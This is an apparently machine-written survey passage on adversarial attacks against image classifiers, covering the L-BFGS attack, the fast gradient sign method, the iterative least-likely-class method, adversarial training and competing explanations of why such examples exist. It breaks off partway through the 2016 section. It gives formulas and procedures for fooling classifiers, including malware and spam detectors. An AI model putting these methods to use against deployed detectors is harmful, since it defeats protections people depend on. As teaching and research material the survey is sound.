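# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers and how they led to attacks on 3D data: the fast gradient sign, least-likely-class and one-pixel methods

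## Image classifiers and the first adversarial examples (to 2013)

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it. The altered picture, which a person would still label as before, is called an adversarial example, and its difference from the original is called the perturbation. In 2013 two research groups independently showed how to compute such perturbations from a neural network's gradients. Most later attacks, on photographs and then on 3D scans stored as sets of points, differ in how the attacker searches for the perturbation and what limits its size.

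### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 numbers, and a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072, because each colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide them by 255 so that the network receives values between 0 and 1.

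Research in this field often uses three image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training. Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, count 14,197,122 photographs in ImageNet, though attackers generally use a subset sorted into 1,000 classes.

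A neural network passes the list of pixel values through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and outputs one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

Suppose a classifier sorts images with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, into three classes. Its score for "cat" is 3x₁ + x₂, for "dog" x₁ + 2x₂, and for "ship" −x₁ + x₂. The image (0.5, 0.5) gets the scores 2, 1.5 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078, so the classifier labels it "cat".

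The loss is a single number for how wrong that answer is. For classifiers it is nearly always the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

L(θ, x, y) = −ln p(y)

θ stands for the network's weights, x for the image and y for the correct label. If the toy image is a cat, the loss is −ln 0.574 ≈ 0.555. The loss is zero when the probability of the correct class is 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

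Training changes a classifier's weights to lower the loss. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), presents an attack as the reverse, in which the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

- Training: minimise L(θ, x, y) over θ.
- Attack: maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, where the perturbation δ must stay within a permitted set.

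Backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to either a network's weights or its input. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust the network. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

For the toy cat, the input gradient is about (−1.01, 0.35), so the loss grows if the first pixel gets darker and the second brighter. Lowering the first pixel by 0.1 should add about 0.101 to the loss, but it actually adds 0.109, from 0.555 to 0.664. The gradient is exact only for infinitesimal steps, and later methods differ in how far they rely on it for larger ones. Lowering the first pixel by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.1 gives "cat" and "dog" equal scores of 1.5, and a slightly larger change in the same direction makes the answer "dog".

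### How large, and by whom

"Small" needs a measure. Suppose four grey pixels have the values 100, 150, 200 and 50, and an attacker changes them to 108, 150, 196 and 50. The perturbation is (8, 0, −4, 0), and there are three common ways to state its size:

- ℓ∞, the largest single change, is 8.
- ℓ2, the Euclidean length, is √(8² + 4²) ≈ 8.94.
- ℓ0, the number of entries changed, is 2.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget may change every pixel in the image slightly, while one with an ℓ0 budget may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. The budget is written ε (epsilon). Some papers measure pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so ε = 8 in one paper and ε = 0.031 in another are the same limit, 8/255. Only an ℓ0 budget is the same number on both scales, because it counts pixels. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) count a pixel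 once for ℓ0 even if all three of its colour values change. They also acknowledge that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly.

A claim about an attack also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, further divides black-box attacks by whether the model returns its probabilities or only the final label. Attacks are harder when it returns only the label. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that even a black-box attacker knows what task the classifier performs and, for images, that its inputs are pixels.

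An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a specific wrong class chosen in advance. The choice of target considerably affects the reported results, so Carlini and Wagner give separate results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest one and a random one.

An attack's success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier mislabels or, if the attack is targeted, assigns to the target class. Including images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack can inflate this rate. A classifier with 80% accuracy misclassifies a fifth of the images with no perturbation, so a fair count includes only images it classified correctly before the attack.

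An adversarial example made for one model may also fool another, a property called transfer. An attacker without access to a model's internals can therefore try to fool it by training a substitute model, using the substitute's gradients to make adversarial examples, and submitting them to the target.

### Evasion at test time

Security researchers studied adversarial attacks on spam filters well before anyone tried them on photographs. Biggio and Roli trace this work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. A linear filter adds up one weight per word, so an attacker can start with the words that have the largest weights.

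A nonlinear classifier has no such fixed list of weights, and by 2013 many people believed this made it safer. Šrndić and Laskov reported that year that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Biggio and Roli later judged the attack too weak because it was suited to linear models. An attacker can use the gradient in place of fixed weights to find which features matter most at a given input and in which direction to change them.

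Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built an attack on this idea. (The paper dates from 2013 and went online in 2017; Šrndić and Laskov are among its authors.) "Test time" means that the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters only what the finished model receives. Let g(x) be the classifier's score, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker solves:

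minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance and d_max the budget. The algorithm takes a small step against the gradient of g, moves the sample back to the edge of the permitted region if it has left it, and repeats until progress stops.

Their demonstration on MNIST turned a "3" into a "7" for a linear classifier trained on 100 digits. The attack could change the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, about as much as turning 20 pixels from black to white, and did so in steps of ten levels. The classifier reliably accepted the result as a "7", though it only weakly resembled one. The change was visible, however, and Yuan and colleagues remark that a human could easily tell the altered digits apart.

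The serious test was on PDF malware, with 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The detectors counted keywords in each file's structure. Removing an embedded object tends to corrupt a PDF, so Biggio and colleagues let the attacker only add keywords. Five to ten additions almost always got past a linear detector. The success rate fell only slightly when the attacker did not have the detector and instead trained a substitute on 100 files the detector had labelled. This was an early demonstration that an attack built against one model can transfer to another.

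Neural networks at first seemed much harder to attack. Their score was nearly flat far from the boundary between the classes, so the gradient was close to zero and gradient descent barely moved the sample. Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective that pulled the sample towards known harmless files, and the attack then worked. Defenders of image classifiers would later make the same mistake of taking a vanishing gradient for robustness.

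### The L-BFGS attack

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the class a network assigned it. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned and were not thinking about attackers. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

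For an image x with m pixel values, a classifier f and a chosen wrong label l, they posed this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The problem is to find the shortest perturbation r that moves the image into class l while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image. This limit on pixel values is the "box" in "box-constrained". In the toy classifier, the shortest perturbation that turns the cat into a "dog" is the earlier step, (−0.2, 0.1), extended very slightly. Its length is about 0.224, whereas darkening only the first pixel would require a change of 0.25.

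In a deep network the condition f(x + r) = l has no usable formula, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c·|r| + L(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss now refers to the target label, so lowering it makes class l more probable. The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalised. If c is too large, the best perturbation is zero, and if it is too small, the image is classified as l but changes more than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the successful image closest to the original. (The paper specifies the smallest c that works, which seems to be a slip, since the largest c that works gives the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner restate the search as one for the c that gives the least distance.) Each run uses L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients.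 A network's loss surface has many local minima, so the result is a good perturbation but not provably the smallest.

This search is slow. If an attacker tries ten values of c and L-BFGS takes 20 steps for each, one adversarial example takes 200 forward and backward passes through the network. That is tolerable for a demonstration on 64 photographs, but much less so for training on adversarial examples, which Szegedy and colleagues already had in mind, because the examples must be constantly replaced as the network changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) called such training impractical at the time for this reason.

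The attack worked on every sample Szegedy and colleagues tried, in every network they studied. They altered a range of photographs that AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, had classified correctly, and the network then labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale, or about 1.7 grey levels out of 255. This figure is a root mean square over all pixel values, so individual pixels may have changed more.

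On MNIST, distortions of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of several networks to 0%. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters far more than its size, and a model's accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to its accuracy under attack.

### Transfer and the early guess

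Szegedy and colleagues then tested whether the perturbations were specific to a single network. They split the MNIST training images in half and trained two small networks with different layer sizes, N1 and N2, on the first half, and a third, N3, built like N1, on the second. They altered the test images to fool one network and tested all three on the results. In a second round they enlarged the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1.

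| Test images altered to fool | Distortion | Error of N1 | Error of N2 | Error of N3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| N2 | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| N3 | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| none (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| N1, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| N2, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| N3, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| none (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

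The adversarial examples do transfer between networks, but the upper half of the table shows a weaker effect than the paper's reputation suggests. Against a network trained on other images, the smallest perturbations raised the error from about 2% to between 5% and 8%, while the enlarged ones raised it to between 22% and 50%. This makes sense because an image that only just crosses one network's decision boundary can easily fail to cross another's. Biggio and Roli argue more generally that the smallest perturbation measures how sensitive a model is, while a security test should let the attacker use the whole perturbation budget to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

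Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling almost never hits but which are found near practically every image, much as there are rational numbers close to every real number. They also bounded how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The eight bounds they list multiply to roughly 790,000, which would allow a tiny perturbation to grow enormously but does not prove that one does. These ideas led to the early guess, as Goodfellow and colleagues summarise it, that adversarial examples were caused by the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps along with too little regularisation (the techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely).

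The 2013 results did not fit well with the guess that extreme nonlinearity causes adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had also attacked a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, which is almost linear, and an average distortion of 0.062 reduced its accuracy to zero. The two deeper networks they compared it with required similar distortions, 0.058 and 0.065. It is also hard to explain why pockets peculiar to one network would appear in a second network trained on different images. Within a year, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite explanation, that the networks are too linear, and used it to derive an attack that needs a single gradient.

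## The fast gradient sign method (2014)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value in an image by the same small amount ε, up or down depending on the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues published it with an explanation of why adversarial examples exist and an experiment in training a network to resist them. The attack has held up better than the explanation, which several later accounts have challenged or refined.

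### Deriving the step

The attacker wants the perturbation δ that raises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) the most, while no pixel value changes by more than ε. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so Goodfellow and colleagues, who write J for the loss, replaced the loss with its straight-line approximation at the original image:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the gradient's entry for pixel value i. The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum. An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others, which means the attacker can maximise the products one at a time. Each is largest when δᵢ equals ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. In a single formula:

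x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The loss then rises by approximately ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). The sizes of the gradient entries don't affect the perturbation, so a pixel value that hardly affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it a lot. The ℓ∞ limit allows this because it applies to each pixel value separately. Under an ℓ2 limit, the same reasoning gives a step along the gradient itself, so pixel values with larger gradient entries change more.

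In the toy classifier of the previous section, the gradient for the cat image (0.5, 0.5) was about (−1.01, 0.35), so FGSM darkens the first pixel by ε and brightens the second by ε. At ε = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.148, compared with 0.136 under the approximation. The scores for "cat" and "dog" become 2 − 2ε and 1.5 + ε, so the answer changes to "dog" once ε exceeds 1/6, or about 0.167. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation, (−0.2, 0.1), needed a larger change to one pixel but was slightly shorter overall than FGSM's (0.224 against 0.236).

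FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while the L-BFGS search in the earlier example took 200. It needs no search and has no constant to tune. Its drawback is that it relies entirely on the slope at the starting image.

### Where the step is exact

For logistic regression, the simplest two-class classifier, this reliance costs nothing. The classifier computes a score w·x + b from weights w and a constant b, and the label y is +1 or −1. Its loss is

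ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

which always rises as y(w·x + b) falls. The attacker therefore only has to push that quantity down as far as possible. It is a plain weighted sum of pixel values, so its slope is the same everywhere, and the best perturbation is −yε·sign(w) for every image with label y and every ε. It lowers the quantity by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst possible loss is:

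ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

Goodfellow and colleagues' published version also multiplies the ε‖w‖₁ term by y, which is correct only for the class labelled +1. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, use the same simplification for linear classifiers with any decreasing convex loss, with perturbations limited to an ellipsoid.

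This guarantee does not hold for deep networks. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is exactly linear as long as the same units stay switched on, but a step of size ε can switch many units on or off. Suppose the score for the correct class falls by 1 per unit of change in some pixel for the first 0.05, and then rises by 2 per unit. If ε is 0.1, the method changes the pixel by 0.1 in this direction, and the score ends up 0.05 higher than it began. Iterative attacks reduce this problem by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient each time.

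### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues began from the precision of digital images. A file with 8 bits per colour value cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should give the same answer when every value shifts by less than that. For a linear model it may not. If the model multiplies the image by weights w, the perturbation changes the output by w·δ. Choosing δ = ε·sign(w) makes all the contributions point the same way, and with n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m they add up to:

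εmn

The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation is ε however many pixels the image has, while its effect grows in proportion to n.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the output shifts by about 5.9. That would move a logistic classifier from 95% confidence in one class to 95% confidence in the other, although no pixel changes by more than one grey level.

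Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of εm√n when the weights are similar in magnitude. In this example that is 0.015, or 388 times smaller than the aligned shift. This would explain why random noise had so little effect in the 2013 experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

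Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like linear models for this argument to apply, because engineers deliberately design them that way. ReLUs are linear on each side of zero, and a maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums, also consists of linear pieces. Even networks built from S-shaped sigmoid units are usually tuned to stay in the nearly straight middle of the curve. Engineers prefer linear behaviour because it makes networks easier to train, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it also makes them easier to attack.

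### What the attack did

The experiments used small ε values for photographs and a large one, 0.25 (about 64 grey levels), for the handwritten digits in MNIST. They could use the large value because MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits when every pixel has changed by that much.

| Data | Model | ε | Error on attacked images | Average confidence in wrong answers |
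|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Shallow softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | Logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | not stated |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of unaltered 3s and 7s. The CIFAR-10 budget cannot be compared directly with budgets on the 0–1 scale, because preprocessing had given the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5.

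The best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled correctly. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, the network labelled it "gibbon" with high confidence, although the two pictures look the same. This ε corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion of pixel values. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues reproduce the example in their survey, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). It is only one photograph, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave no error rate for ImageNet as a whole.

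The success of such a crude step is evidence that the networks are close to linear over a distance of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image of a "4" steadily along the FGSM direction. The ten class scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε, which counts against the older idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny isolated pockets. An attacker mainly has to find the right direction, and almost any sufficiently long step along it will work.

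Broad regions also make transfer less surprising, since two networks need only roughly similar gradients for one perturbation to work on both. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks even assign the same wrong class because each resembles the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. They made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear because its confidence peaks around stored points and fades with distance. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they predicted the same class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF and maxout networks, the figure was 54.3%. The gap supports the hypothesis, but 54.3% is high for a supposedly nonlinear model, and they concluded that the RBF network also had a strong linear component.

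The RBF network offered some protection by having low confidence in its mistakes. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% on those mistakes, compared with 60.6% on clean images. However, such networks generalise poorly, and every deeper version with enough of the RBF nonlinearity to resist the attack also had a high error on the training data.

Two other possible remedies did little. The first was to use a generative model, in the hope that training it to represent what digits look like, and not merely to separate them, would make it harder to fool. One such model had an error rate of 0.88% on clean examples and 97.5% under attack. The second was to average the outputs of several networks so that their individual weaknesses would cancel out. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of examples made against the whole ensemble, and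 still 87.9% of those made against only one member.

### Training on the attack

Because FGSM is so cheap, a trainer can produce fresh adversarial examples at every training step. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with a mixture:

αL(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)L(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

They set α to 0.5, giving clean and attacked images equal weight, and tried no other value. In this method, called adversarial training, the attacked images always target the current version of the network, so the network cannot simply memorise a fixed set of them.

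Adversarial training reduced a maxout network's test error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training. The average test error over five runs was 0.782%, compared with 1.14% for the same large network without adversarial training.

The effect on robustness was much larger. Error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network remained overconfident when it was wrong, with an average confidence of 81.4%. Adversarial examples made for the original network gave the new one an error of 19.6%, slightly higher than the 17.9% from examples made with its own gradients. This is odd, because an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one using examples made for a different model. It suggests that training had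 made the gradients partly misleading, and iterative attacks later broke networks trained this way.

Training on random noise of the same size as the attack's changes did little to protect a network against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel and another with noise drawn evenly from the range −ε to ε. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM images, about the same as with no special training. Because of the cancellation described above, noise has almost no effect on a weighted sum, so it rarely produces a hard case for the network to learn from.

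Penalizing large weights did not substitute for training on the attack either. In logistic regression, the term ε‖w‖₁ resembles the L1 penalty used to shrink weights. *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization* (Zuo, 2018) develops this connection into a theory for one-layer models. An ordinary L1 penalty is added to the loss and remains however well the classifier performs, while the adversarial term sits inside the loss and stops mattering once the classifier is right by a wide margin. For the maxout network, an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the training error above 5%, though adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but brought no improvement.

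### Is linearity enough?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accepted that linear models can have adversarial examples but denied that linearity and many dimensions explain them. Their first objection was that if an image gains pixels of the same kind, the perturbation's effect, εmn, grows with n, but so does the score it has to overcome, and the ratio stays the same.

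They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, adding a little noise, and training a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary as far as it can from the nearest training images. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. To make the SVM misclassify 99% of the test digits, the attacker needed an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both work out to a change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the attack was no less visible in the large images, even though they had about fifty times as many dimensions.

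Their second objection is a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its classification, an attacker has to turn the right half past mid-grey, where a person would change their answer too.

Both objections are about how much evidence each pixel carries. In the black-and-white problem, every useful pixel differs by 1 between the classes, so an attacker needs ε = 0.5. If the classes differ by only 0.01 per pixel over thousands of pixels, a linear classifier can be very accurate, yet an ε just above 0.005 will defeat it. The εmn argument correctly shows how tiny changes add up, but it doesn't explain why a classifier should depend on evidence that tiny changes can reverse.

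Tanay and Griffin proposed that the boundary between classes often lies very close to the data because it tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose all images of one class are near (0.2, 0.5) and all images of the other are near (0.8, 0.5). The boundary x₁ = 0.5 is about 0.3 from both classes. The boundary (x₁ − 0.5) + 10(x₂ − 0.5) = 0 is only about 0.03 from them, so an attacker who changes x₂ needs a perturbation a tenth as long. Tests on ordinary images won't reveal this difference, because x₂ is always about 0.5 in those images and both boundaries classify them identically.

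They attributed the tilt to overfitting. They measured it as the angle between an SVM's weights and those of a classifier that picks the class with the nearest average image. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased this angle from about 4° to 83° and changed the perturbations from visible strokes resembling a 3 or a 7 to faint noise like that in the panda photograph. At the weakest settings, the error on training data approached zero while the error on test data rose, the usual sign of overfitting. They suspected that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same fault, but acknowledged that nobody knew how to regularise such networks effectively. Kim, Seo and Jeon later conjectured in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

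### Noise or real evidence

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that adversarial perturbations contain a great deal of useful information about the classes, which would be unexpected if the perturbations only exploited overfitting. The researchers argued that images hold "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class in new images but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not teach a network to rely on a cat's ears rather than a faint texture that predicts cats equally well.

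For their main experiment, they built training sets that looked wrongly labelled. They chose a new class for each image, added a small perturbation that made a standard network assign the image to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", although only the perturbation was catlike. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

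With new classes chosen at random, the network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and normal training gave 95.3%. It reached 87.9% on a restricted version of ImageNet. Some of this accuracy could come from visible features, because the perturbations may also shift those slightly towards the new label. A second version of the experiment ruled this out by always moving a given class to the same new class. The visible features then consistently indicated the wrong class, so relying on them could only lower accuracy, but the network still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on restricted ImageNet.

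This is the clearest evidence that overfitting is not the whole explanation, because a quirk of one training set would not help another network classify new photographs. It also offers a reason for classifiers to rely on faint evidence, which the linear account lacked, and an explanation of transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the designs that learned most from them were also the ones that the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often.

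Some adversarial examples seem to fall outside this account. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and that teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. Overfitting or accident may therefore still explain some adversarial examples.

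### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares networks on families of image datasets designed to vary the input dimension, and consistently finds that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the dimension increases. Tanay and Griffin saw the opposite with their enlarged digits, although they tested a single linear classifier. The 2026 study also finds that real data violate key assumptions of the geometric theories, and suggests that high dimension alone may not be enough to explain adversarial examples.

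Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead measured the dimension of the region of images that a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network assigned a chosen class at least 90% probability, and repeated this many times. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, whereas real photographs of one class vary along roughly 10 by the same measure. A region that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every image, so a short step is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had class regions of lower dimension, down to about 250. This is only a correlation, and adversarial training could be changing both robustness and dimension without one causing the other.

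A third line of work examines how networks represent features internally. They appear to represent features such as "furry" or "has wheels" as directions in the space of their activations. They often represent more features than that space has dimensions, which is called superposition, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. For example, three features in two dimensions can point 120° apart. If an attacker lowers the first two by one unit each, the activation along the third direction rises by one unit, although the third feature has not changed. Ordinary images rarely combine features in ways that make this interference large, but an attacker can choose a combination that does.

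Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks where they could compute the true class after any change. The networks had two linear layers with a narrow middle and had to identify which group of inputs had the largest sum. Representing 6 classes in 2 dimensions made the networks vulnerable, and the best perturbation followed from the angles between the class directions. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, found nearly the same perturbation, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0). With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.92.

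With a middle layer as wide as the number of classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Both kinds of network were entirely linear, so this result separates the effect of linearity from that of superposition more clearly than the black-and-white images did. Linearity makes the best perturbation easy to calculate, but in this task the vulnerability came from compression.

The experiment also isolates a cause of transfer. Networks trained from different random starts on uncorrelated inputs arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. The transfer rate rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

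Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied another small model, which compressed 100 features into 20 units. They found that more superposition generally made the model more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They also estimated how many features were active in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier. In its last group of layers, clean images activated about 126 features, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. In the first layer, FGSM raised the count more than PGD did. One step along the initial gradient seems to disturb early layers but exploit little of the interference in deeper ones, which fits the limits of a straight-line approximation.

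The evidence is weaker for real image classifiers, because nobody can yet adjust superposition in them directly. Stevinson and colleagues came closest by inserting a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network. When this layer had 2 dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the angles between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary.

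Their results also cast doubt on whether stronger regularisation would help. In a transformer without any narrow layer, increasing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of effective dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Gorton and Lewis add that superposition could also explain the results with relabelled training sets, since the perturbations would carry mixtures of useful features. That experiment is therefore evidence against pure overfitting, but it does not distinguish between non-robust features and superposition. The linear account also has difficulty explaining the one-pixel attack of 2017, in which effects cannot accumulate over many pixels.

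## The iterative least-likely-class method and photographed attacks (2016)

The iterative least-likely-class method changes an image in many small steps until a network assigns it to the class to which it originally gave the lowest probability. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced it in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, along with a simpler untargeted version. They printed the altered images, photographed the prints with a phone and checked whether the network still mislabelled them. The least-likely-class method was by far the strongest attack on image files, but photographing the prints stopped it from working more often than it stopped any other attack tested.

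The iterative least-likely-class method was a response to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of which are nearly alike. FGSM lowers the probability of the correct class without controlling which class replaces it, so on ImageNet it may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. That counts as a success but shows little about how badly an attacker could mislead the network. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes each, and these differ enough that almost any mistake is a clear one.

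### Many small steps

FGSM takes one step of size ε. The basic iterative method takes many steps of a smaller size α, computes a new gradient before each one, and keeps the total change within ε:

x₀ = x, and xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₙ, y)))

The clipping function treats each pixel value separately. If x is the original value and x′ the value after a step, on the scale from 0 to 255, it returns:

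min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′))

If a pixel value is 250 and ε is 8, the value could range from 242 to 258, but an image file cannot hold a value above 255, so it must stay between 242 and 255. In steps of 1, it can reach 255 after five steps or 242 after eight, and clipping then keeps it from going further. These limits are measured from the original image, so the total change never exceeds ε.

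Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, the smallest change an 8-bit file can record, and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. With ε = 8, a pixel value can move the wrong way once and still reach the edge of its allowed range. They chose the formula by rule of thumb to keep the amount of computation manageable.

In the earlier example, the slope reverses after a pixel has changed by 0.05, so a single FGSM step of 0.1 overshoots. Repeated steps of 0.01 would change the pixel by about 0.05, and the reversing gradient would then keep it close to that point. Projected gradient descent, which later became a standard test for defences, is nearly the same as this iterative procedure but usually begins from a random start.

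### Aiming at the least likely class

To turn a dog into an airplane, the attacker has to specify a target. Kurakin and colleagues let the network's own output decide. They ran the clean image through the network once, took the class with the lowest probability as the target y_LL, and then repeated this step:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₙ, y_LL)))

The loss is now computed for the target class, as in the L-BFGS attack. Lowering this loss makes the target more probable, so the plus sign in the basic iterative method's update becomes a minus. Wiyatno and colleagues liken this to training on a false label.

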